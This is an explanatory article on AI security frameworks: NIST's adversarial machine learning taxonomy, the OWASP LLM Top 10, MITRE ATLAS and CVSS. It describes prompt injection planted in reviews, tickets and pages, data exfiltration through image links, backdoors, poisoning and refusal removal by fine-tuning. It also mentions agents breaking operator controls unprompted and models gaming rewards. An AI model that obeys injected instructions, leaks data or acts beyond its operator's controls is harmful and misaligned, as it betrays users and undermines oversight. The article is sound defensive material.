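# Security frameworks and vulnerability taxonomies for AI applications

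## What are AI security frameworks?

AI security frameworks are public documents that organise the work of protecting AI systems against attack. Some classify attacks, others rank risks, score flaws or list safeguards, and a few are laws. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers work on software security, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on large language models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a record of how attackers target AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the European Union's AI Act includes cybersecurity duties.

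Security teams used shared lists of vulnerabilities long before language models arrived. OWASP issued its first Top 10, for web applications, in 2003. Such lists give testers, programmers and regulators the same name for the same problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition of NIST's taxonomy, gives a common vocabulary as one of its aims, because the machine-learning and cybersecurity communities had developed different terms.

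### The parts of an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. An LLM application is the software built around the model, such as an online shop's assistant that answers customers' questions about kettles, deliveries and returns.

The model sits in the middle. Its developer trained it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it continued text well. The shop either rents access to the model or downloads the weights. Attackers can tamper with the model before the shop gets it, by planting text on web pages that the developer will collect as training data or by altering a downloadable copy. Once the assistant is running, anyone who can type a question can also probe the model.

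The shop's programmers add a system prompt, which instructs the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's goods, and never reveal another customer's details. Customers do not see this text. An attacker normally cannot edit it, but can get the model to repeat it, and can send messages that contradict it in the hope that the model follows them instead.

A model's training data doesn't include yesterday's orders, so the software searches the shop's records for passages relevant to the question (the returns policy, the customer's order, reviews of the kettle) and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It exposes the application to attack by anyone who can add text to the sources it searches, including someone who posts a product review and never uses the assistant.

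Tools let the model act. Programmers give it descriptions of a few functions, such as tracking a parcel or sending an email. When the model writes a function's name and fills in the details, ordinary code carries out the request. Vassilev and colleagues mention web browsing and the command line among the tools that developers have connected to LLMs. A web page that a tool fetches may contain an attacker's text, and a model under an attacker's influence will use its tools with the shop's permissions. An agent is an application that pursues a goal by choosing its own tool calls.

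The last risk is the model's output. If the shop's website displays replies without checking them, an attacker who can steer the model can get malicious code into a customer's browser. Less noticeably, the attacker can have the model include a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data in the link's address. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends that data to the attacker.

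### Why ordinary software security does not cover all of it

Much of the shop's defence is conventional security work, though the model brings new risks. The assistant runs on servers that need updates, behind accounts that need strong passwords. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on such platforms to the existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

When ordinary software has a flaw, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and test the correction. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so no line of code contains a rule such as one against revealing other customers' details, and a reviewer cannot read the model's weights like code. If the developer trains a bad response away, a differently worded request may bring it back. Attackers can also target the training data, which has no counterpart in older software.

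AI defences also come with few guarantees. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers therefore adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (the theorems concern the limits of what can be proved within a formal system). NIST presented the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. If that is right, the defences listed in any framework have worked so far but may later fail, so the framework's date matters a great deal.

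The other difficulty is that an LLM takes in instructions and data through the same channel. Web programmers long ago faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor who types a fragment of a command can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

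An LLM has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the customer's question, the retrieved reviews and the tool results as one long sequence of word fragments. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt priority. But the model learns to follow those markers from examples, so it follows them only most of the time, and a sentence in a kettle review can still work as an instruction. The shop can limit the damage from outside, for instance by restricting the tools, but it cannot isolate the review inside the model as it would inside a database.

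### The vocabulary of attack and defence

Security specialists traditionally ask how an attack affects three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it, and the shop loses it when the assistant leaks addresses. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intended, and the shop loses it when an attacker gets the assistant to recommend a fraudulent website. Availability means that legitimate users have timely and reliable access, which a flood of long requests that take a lot of computing can prevent. The terms vary slightly between frameworks. Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where most cybersecurity taxonomies have "confidentiality", because researchers in their field use "privacy" for both the theft of a model's weights or design and the exposure of its training data.

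Five more terms are easy to confuse. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, such as a thief collecting customers' addresses through the assistant. A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products, such as letting a model act on text from strangers without a check. A vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular product that an attacker can exploit. This shop's assistant has one if it follows instructions in a review to email addresses to outsiders. A control is a safeguard that an organisation can put in place and check, such as a rule that the email tool may write only to the customer who asked the question. Vassilev and colleagues use risk to mean a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They decline to recommend how much risk to accept, since that depends on how the system is used.

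The attacks themselves have names that recur in nearly every framework.

- Evasion is altering an input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. An attacker makes small changes to a stop sign, and a car's vision system takes it for a speed limit sign.
- Poisoning is tampering with training data or with a model so that the resulting system misbehaves. A spammer slips misleading examples into the mail from which a spam filter learns, and the filter starts to let spam through.
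- Model extraction is drawing out information about a model that its owner wants to keep. A competitor sends a paid service many thousands of questions and trains a copy on the answers.
- Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. A kettle review ends with an order to email the customer's address to a stranger.

Some of these attacks are older than LLMs. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Prompt injection is an attack on the newer systems. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect when the instructions are in something the application fetches. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support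 tickets and pages as carriers. The indirect form is worse for the shop because the customer using the application is honest and has done nothing unusual.

### What the different frameworks are for

Suppose the attack in the kettle review works and addresses start to leak. The shop's security team will want a name for the attack, which it can find in a taxonomy. It may also want to look for the attacker's other steps, and ATLAS describes how attackers usually proceed.

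OWASP's volunteers rank classes of risk across LLM applications in general, which helps a team decide where to look first. To score one flaw in one product, analysts usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The analyst answers set questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether a user has to do anything for the attack to work, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10.

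To make the repair, the team can use a catalogue of controls such as NIST's SP 800-53. It is a general catalogue that covers topics from access rights to audit logs, and much of it applies to AI systems because they are also computer systems. Only some products face additional legal requirements. For example, the EU AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which would not normally include a shop's kettle assistant.

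| Job | Example | Issuer | What it offers on the kettle review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify attacks | *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev and colleagues | NIST | A class: indirect prompt injection causing a privacy compromise | Voluntary |
| Rank risks | Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | The importance of this class of risk beside others | Voluntary |
| Record attacker behaviour | ATLAS | MITRE | The attacker's steps, from planting the text to taking the data | Voluntary |
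| Score flaws | CVSS | FIRST | A severity score for the flaw in this assistant | Voluntary |
| Prescribe controls | SP 800-53 | NIST | Safeguards, such as giving the assistant no more access than it needs | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for others |
| Impose duties | AI Act | European Union | A duty to withstand such attacks, if the system is high-risk | Binding |

Vassilev and colleagues state that their voluntary guidance creates no legal requirement and no legal defence, so a firm that follows it has no immunity if something goes wrong. But a large customer can write a voluntary framework into a contract, which then requires the supplier to comply.

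The frameworks also overlap in purpose more than a table suggests. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks, defences and where those defences fail. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, is organised around the outcomes in the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework and covers both the risks of AI systems and the use of AI for defence.

### Why recent US documents say "SI"

Some of the newest American titles appear to be about a different subject because federal terminology has changed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

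The order changed the term "artificial intelligence" to "superintelligence" (SI) but kept its meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of SI as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and readers who assume that meaning in a NIST document will misread it.

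The definition may not last. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence. The law firm Wiley (2026) says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording until Congress or an agency acts. The firm also warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards and state laws.

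NIST quickly renamed its project for adapting SP 800-53 to AI. On 20 October, "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) became NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). The planned overlays still cover ordinary systems such as chat assistants and predictive models, and the project's earlier papers keep their "AI" titles. In November, the agency published a report on a workshop about "SI incidents". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) dates the workshop to May, more than four months before the order.

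On 9 November, Hamin and colleagues (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy for comment, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It is numbered SP 2400-102 instead of AI 100-2, and its abstract matches the 2025 one almost word for word, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The draft does differ in substance, since NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents, with a new index for them. Comments close on 18 December 2026, and the 2025 edition remains the finished version until NIST issues a final one.

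Usage has not settled even within government. In early December Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of several federal departments, while California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for US guidance has to try both terms.

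## How are attacks on machine learning classified?

Researchers studying spam filters and network intrusion detectors, which had hostile users from the start, produced the first influential classification of attacks on machine learning. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes.

- Influence is the attacker's way into the system. A causative attack tampers with the training data and so changes what the system learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works by probing the finished system or sending it misleading inputs.
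- Specificity is how narrow the aim is. A targeted attack concerns a particular item, such as one email that has to get through. An indiscriminate attack settles for any error of a general kind.
- Security violation is the harm. In an integrity violation, the system accepts something harmful as harmless. In an availability violation, it makes so many mistakes that people can no longer use it.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block genuine mail. This attack is causative and indiscriminate, and it violates availability. A spammer who rewords a single message until it gets past a trained filter is carrying out an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. Three axes with two values each give eight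 classes, including some that few people had tried in 2006.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph et al., 2011) added privacy as a third violation to the scheme, which previously had no category for stolen information. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) then organised the subject around a model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. It divided knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features that the system measures, the learning algorithm, and the learned parameters. This made claims about defences easier to check, because a defence may stop an attacker who has never seen the model but fail against one who has a copy. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew. The paper's account of capabilities also includes limits on what an attacker can change. For example, the writer of a malicious program can alter the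 file only so far before the program stops working.

Around 2019, several organisations began writing for practitioners. Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) gave engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared list of 17 failures. Attackers cause 11 of these, and the other six can happen without an attacker, as when a system that learns from rewards finds a way to collect them without doing its job. The list also notes which attacks break conventional rules about access. Most attacks on the model itself do not. For example, anyone may send a photograph, even a doctored one, to a public image-recognition service.

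*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, starts with the system instead of the attacker. It divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and lists 78 risks. A team can use such a list while designing a product, before there are any attacks to study. Some entries are ordinary engineering problems, such as irreproducible results.

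NIST's own first attempt was draft IR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Tabassi, Burns and colleagues wrote in 2019. The NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, collected comments on it. The draft sorted the field into attacks, defences and consequences, and so put defences into the same scheme as the attacks they answer. NIST never issued a final version. It started again with a draft by Oprea and Vassilev on 8 March 2023, and NIST published the first finished edition of the new series in January 2024. (In 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and others had taken a different route with the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which follows an attacker's steps and later became ATLAS.)

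### NIST's five dimensions

The 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The stage corresponds to the 2006 axis of influence, and the goal to that of security violation. Specificity is no longer a dimension, but it still appears in the names of classes such as "targeted poisoning".

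Predictive AI, such as a spam filter or a program that estimates house prices, assigns a label or a number to its input. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Most industrial uses of AI were still predictive when Vassilev and colleagues published the 2025 edition. The distinction depends partly on use, since a company can use an LLM to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

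The stages divide mainly into training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, though its effects usually appear later. Evasion, prompt injection and most theft of information happen after deployment. Generative AI has a longer chain of training than predictive AI. One firm trains a general model on web text, another adapts it, and a third builds a product, so an attacker who corrupts the first firm's data can harm the third firm's customers. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its pages. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a presentation on the new edition, put the share of bad data that can cause failures at about 0.001%, or one example in 100,000.

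In NIST's taxonomy, the attacker's goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on how the system is used.

For predictive systems, the taxonomy names six capabilities.

- Training data control: the attacker can insert or modify some of the training examples.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, for instance by sending false updates to a model that many devices train jointly.
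- Testing data control: the attacker can alter the inputs that the finished model receives.
- Label limit: the attacker can submit training examples but cannot choose their labels.
- Source code control: the attacker can modify the learning algorithm or a software library that it uses.
- Query access: the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its answers.

The label limit differs from the other items because it describes something the attacker lacks, which is control over the labels in the training data. It matters for systems such as malware detectors, since anyone can upload a file to a public malware-scanning service, but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious. NIST calls poisoning under this limit "clean-label" poisoning.

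Generative systems have a shorter list of attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, query access, and resource control. An attacker with resource control can change documents or web pages that the application will fetch. Someone who plants an indirect prompt injection in a kettle review has this capability and may have no other.

Attacks can be classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. White-box attacks assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and researchers study them mainly to test a system against the worst case. Knowledge does not always bring capability, since someone who downloads an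 open model knows all its weights but cannot change the copy that a shop is running. Attackers can also gain knowledge during an attack. For example, a competitor who extracts a close copy of a black-box model can plan white-box attacks on the copy.

### The identifiers

The 2025 edition introduced an index with a number for each class. Vassilev's reasons for it included making references to attacks and mitigations precise, supporting software that checks compliance, and helping with teaching. An identifier with two digits after "NISTAML" refers to a broad category, and one with three digits refers to a class.

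| Category | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011; clean-label poisoning .012; data poisoning .013; energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018 |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012; clean-label backdoor .021; evasion .022; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; black-box evasion .025; model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; misaligned outputs .027 |
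| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031; reconstruction .032; membership inference .033; property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; membership inference .033; prompt extraction .035; leaks from user interactions .036; training data attacks .037; data extraction .038; compromise of connected resources .039 |
| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
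| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

An energy-latency attack sends inputs that make a model use as much computing time as possible. Reconstruction recovers the content of training records, while membership inference shows only whether a given record was in the training data. Even that can be harmful if the records come from a study of patients with a rare disease. Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people with some sensitive trait. Prompt extraction gets an application to disclose its system prompt.

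### Two ways to alter a stop sign

An evasion attack on an image classifier is, in its usual mathematical form, a search for the most damaging small change to an image:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The original image is x, a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The model is f, and δ (delta) is the change to the image, with one number for each pixel. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which the attacker tries to raise by changing the image. The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps the size of the change within a limit ε (epsilon), so that a person still recognises the sign.

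There are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the size limit if it has gone over.

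Invisible changes to an image can have large effects on a classifier because many tiny shifts can add up. Suppose a simplified classifier multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker shifts each by 0.01. Each shift moves the score by 0.0001. If the attacker matches the direction of each shift to the sign of its weight, the shifts all add together and the score moves by 10. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03.

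Other attackers instead choose the wrong output they want and look for the smallest change to the input that produces it. Vassilev and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with this approach and with the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. Black-box attackers cannot calculate the gradient, but they can estimate it from the model's outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting image on the real target. This often works because different models learn similar boundaries between classes.

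Eykholt and colleagues carried out evasion attacks in the physical world by putting black and white stickers on road signs. The stickers had to fool a classifier from different distances and angles, and they could be visible as long as they looked harmless.

Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. It handled clean images normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, but it classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a sticker served as the patch. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer had outsourced training to the attacker.

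| Dimension | Stickers on a road sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | BadNets (Gu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Predictive |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, with the trigger shown at deployment |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Integrity violation |
| Capabilities | Testing data control | Training data control, including labels, and testing data control |
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box, since the attacker runs the training |
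| Identifier | NISTAML.022 | NISTAML.023 |

In both cases, a witness would see a car fail to stop at a sign with stickers on it, but the remedies differ. The car's maker can remove a backdoor by training a new model on clean data, but this doesn't prevent the evasion attack, which exploits a cleanly trained model. If the attacker could add images to the training set but not choose their labels, the backdoor would belong to a third class, the clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021), which usually requires more poisoned examples.

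### Where the classes overlap

Prompt injection doesn't fit the scheme as well as the stop-sign attacks do. The index uses "prompt injection" (NISTAML.018) for the direct kind, in which the attacker is the user, and lists it under four goals. A customer of the kettle shop could use it to tie up the assistant with huge tasks (availability), make it promise a refund that the shop's policy forbids (integrity), get it to reveal its system prompt (privacy), or have it write a scam email that its developer trained it to refuse (misuse). Indirect prompt injection has its own number and appears under three goals.

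Vassilev and colleagues say they list some attack classes more than once because the same technique can serve different goals. This fairly describes how attackers work, and putting each technique in only one category would hide most of what prompt injection can do. But their index is inconsistent, because prompt injection has the same number under every goal, while model poisoning has different numbers under availability, integrity and the supply chain. The index also lists the supply chain alongside four kinds of harm, although it is a route by which attacks arrive.

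The index has 36 entries but only 23 different class numbers, because eight of the numbers occur more than once. Anyone who counts incidents by category will therefore count some of them twice. A report that cites only NISTAML.018 leaves out what the attacker achieved, and the number can mislead readers because it starts with the same digits as the availability classes, even where it is listed under another category. A careful report gives both numbers, such as NISTAML.018 under NISTAML.03 for a leak.

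NIST's taxonomy also has gaps. The text treats model extraction as a threat to generative AI, but the index lists it only for predictive systems. The text also describes fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone briefly retrains a model to remove its refusals, but assigns it no number. NIST offers the taxonomy as a starting point and does not claim it is complete.

The broad meaning of "privacy" includes the theft of a model, so a company that sends every "privacy" incident to its data protection officer could misdirect a case of stolen weights in which no personal data leaked. Model theft also requires different defences from data leaks, because differential privacy, the main formal protection for training data, offers no guarantee against model extraction.

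NIST leaves out conventional attacks on infrastructure because its taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. This is reasonable, since ordinary server flaws are already listed elsewhere, but a single file can carry both kinds of attack. Vassilev warned that several common formats for storing models allow code to run on a user's computer when the user loads the model, and pointed to catalogued flaws in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and pickle, a Python file format. A downloaded model might contain a backdoor in its weights, which the taxonomy covers in detail, and an ordinary malicious program in its packaging. A team that checked only for the backdoor would miss the malicious program. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this problem when discussing supply chains, and report that security works best when it covers data, models, software,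 networks and storage together.

NIST's taxonomy also excludes accidental failures, such as inaccuracy or failures caused by design mistakes, whereas Microsoft's 2019 list has a separate section for them.

### How well the defences work

The taxonomy also covers mitigations, but Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that most are empirical and come without proof. Such defences can fail against new attacks, as has happened repeatedly with evasion. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. The inventors of many such defences had tested them only against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence before attacking it.

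Three defences against evasion have held up better than others. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training set with their correct labels. This makes the model more resistant, but training takes more computation and the model is usually less accurate on normal images. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a proof guarantees that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can alter the result, though this guarantee usually covers only some inputs. Formal verification checks mathematically whether any permitted change would alter the model's answer, but it takes so much computation that it scales poorly to large networks.

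Backdoors are even harder to rule out. One approach is to look for training examples that differ from the rest, and another is to try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. Both depend on assumptions about the attack, such as that the trigger always looks the same. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. If every photograph of a cow in a training set has grass in it, no one can tell from the data alone whether an attacker put the grass there.

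Differential privacy is the clearest exception to the lack of guarantees. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on, so an attacker can guess that a record with an unusually low loss was in the training data. Differential privacy limits what such guesses can reveal by adding a measured amount of randomness. In its original form, it ensures that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a privacy setting unrelated to the limit on changes to an image. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from the result about whether the record was included.

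Strong settings reduce accuracy, however, and organisations often choose weak ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value the factor exceeds 300 million, so the formula alone guarantees very little. Actual leakage may be far lower than the worst case, and NIST recommends measuring it. Auditors plant artificial records in the training data and test whether an attacker can detect them.

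Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) quotes Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, as saying that "the number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques". In the presentation on the new edition, Vassilev went further and called security "intractable" because of the impossibility results. The taxonomy claims only that common mitigations have limits, which is easier to defend because a limit on one method does not rule out others, including protections outside the model such as tighter permissions.

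### The draft of November 2026

The 2025 edition classifies agents as a kind of generative system and covers their security in less than a page. The result of each tool call goes back into the model's input for the next step, so hostile text in any result can redirect every step that follows. Vassilev noted in 2025 that agents have the weaknesses of generative AI and that their tools add new risks, since an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or copy data out of its environment. Research on agent security was still at an early stage at the time.

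The existing classes cover only part of such an attack. Suppose a hostile web page gets a shop's agent to search the order database and email the contents to a stranger. The 2025 index has numbers for the way in, indirect prompt injection (.015), and for the harm, compromise of connected resources (.039), but none for the steps between, where the agent chooses its tools and acts on their results.

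The draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, has a new index of attacks on agents alongside a general index of attacks on SI systems, according to NIST. Five of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition also wrote the draft. In it, Hamin and colleagues keep the same hierarchy of machine-learning methods, life-cycle stages, and attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, so the new index extends the existing scheme. Because NIST may revise any entry after the comment period, a report that cites a number from the draft should name the edition.

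NIST had also received advice to extend the old scheme. In January 2026, it published a request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026). It set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and asked about risks from the models inside them. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies, and its first conclusion from them was that NIST should extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one.

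In that request, NIST asked about models that nobody has compromised but that still cause security failures, because they satisfy the letter of their instructions in a harmful way or pursue the wrong objective. This risk is hard to fit into any taxonomy of attacks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) uses the term "SI control incident" for a closely related event, in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. An analyst can record the type of system and the stage at which such an incident happened, but NIST's other three dimensions stay blank because there is no attacker whose goal, capability and knowledge could be described.

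## What does the OWASP list for LLM applications rank?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten broad classes of risk by how much attention they deserve across the industry. The list covers more than attacks. For example, Misinformation, seventh in the current edition, includes cases in which a model is wrong without anyone intending harm. NIST's taxonomy omits such cases. A risk's rank does not measure its danger to a particular product. Excessive Agency is third, but it poses little risk to a shop whose assistant has no tools.

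OWASP's GenAI Security Project issued the first edition of the list in 2023, when the risks were still theoretical. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that prompt injection seemed comparable at the time to SQL injection, which careful programmers could largely avoid. He now thinks prompt injection is unavoidable.

The second edition came out in November 2024 under the title "2025". OWASP's download page dates the third edition 3 August 2026, though the cover at first had the following day's date (OWASP, 2026). Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language guide to the official document, found that nine days later OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. Citations need the year because OWASP reuses its numbers across editions. For example, LLM07:2025 is System Prompt Leakage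 and LLM07:2026 is Misinformation.

Each entry describes a risk, gives example attack scenarios and lists mitigations. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* has 15 mitigations, which is a lot for a small team to choose from.

### The ten entries of 2026

Prompt Injection has ranked first in all three editions. OWASP defines it as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that this input can come from a legitimate user as well as an attacker. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from an NTT Data company in Japan, describes one of OWASP's examples. An attacker plants text in a support ticket that an employee's AI assistant reads. The assistant then uses the employee's access rights to copy out code or a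 database that the attacker could not have opened. OWASP advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. The 2026 edition also covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and those that stay in an assistant's memory and affect later sessions.

Sensitive Information Disclosure is the exposure of confidential or private data through an unauthorised channel. A user can cause it unintentionally by pasting personal details or a password into an application that later reveals them to someone else. OWASP mainly advises giving the application access only to the data it needs.

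An application has Excessive Agency when it can do damage because its makers gave it more functions, wider permissions or more independence than its job requires. The kettle shop's assistant needs to look up orders. If the programmers connect it to a general database tool that can also delete them, a single ambiguous request may cause it to delete records. The remedy is to remove unnecessary tools and narrow the rest. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems…* that Wilson also recommends human approval for anything hard to reverse. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, objected to such limits, telling ReversingLabs that restricted agents will be less able to find and fix their own security flaws. OWASP's definition allows for an agent that does repairs, since it covers only agency beyond what the task requires, but it is hard to know in advance how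 much a task will require.

Supply Chain covers components a team gets from others, including models, datasets, software packages and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves). An attacker might replace a popular adapter with a tampered copy. Teams should verify where each component came from and whether anyone has altered it.

Data and Model Poisoning covers tampering with training data, model weights, or the documents an application searches. A competitor could use it to make the shop's assistant recommend the competitor's kettles. The main defence is controlling who can add or change data, supported by monitoring for anomalies. The entry overlaps with Supply Chain because downloading a poisoned model falls under both.

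Unbounded Consumption means an application sets no effective limit on the computing its users can trigger. Attackers can exploit this to overload the service, run up a ruinous bill or send enough queries to copy the model. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, so limiting requests no longer gives much protection. OWASP recommends spending caps, limits based on the amount of text the model processes, and automatic cut-offs for runaway agents.

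Misinformation is false or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another agent. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Invicti, which sells security testing for web applications, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. OWASP advises developers to base answers on authoritative, current sources and to have the application verify claims before it acts on them.

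Hidden Context Exposure replaces System Prompt Leakage. It covers everything in the model's input that the user is not supposed to see, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. A leak may be harmless, but it becomes serious if the text contains a password or helps an attacker plan the next step. For example, the kettle assistant's tool descriptions might reveal that it can issue refunds and what details it needs to do so. Developers should assume that users can discover this text, so they should keep secrets out of it and never rely on it alone to control access.

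Vector and Embedding Weaknesses are flaws in the search that supplies an application with documents. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so software can find related passages by comparing their embeddings. When several companies store their embeddings in one shared system, an attacker may be able to infer what another customer's documents contain. SC Media, in an article produced with the OWASP project, notes that this can happen even when every user has to log in. The main defence is a database that applies each user's permissions to every search.

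Improper Output Handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. The 2026 edition extends this entry to programmers' terminals, where control codes in a model's reply can change what the screen shows. Developers should treat the output like text from a stranger, converting it to a harmless form for its destination and, in database queries, sending it separately from the command.

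Eric counted six of the ten entries whose defences rely mainly on three familiar measures: minimal access, authorisation checks outside the model, and checks on output before anything uses it. Poisoning is a partial seventh. A team that works down the list one entry at a time will therefore repeat much of the work. The three measures do little about a tampered model, a huge bill or false output that sounds plausible.

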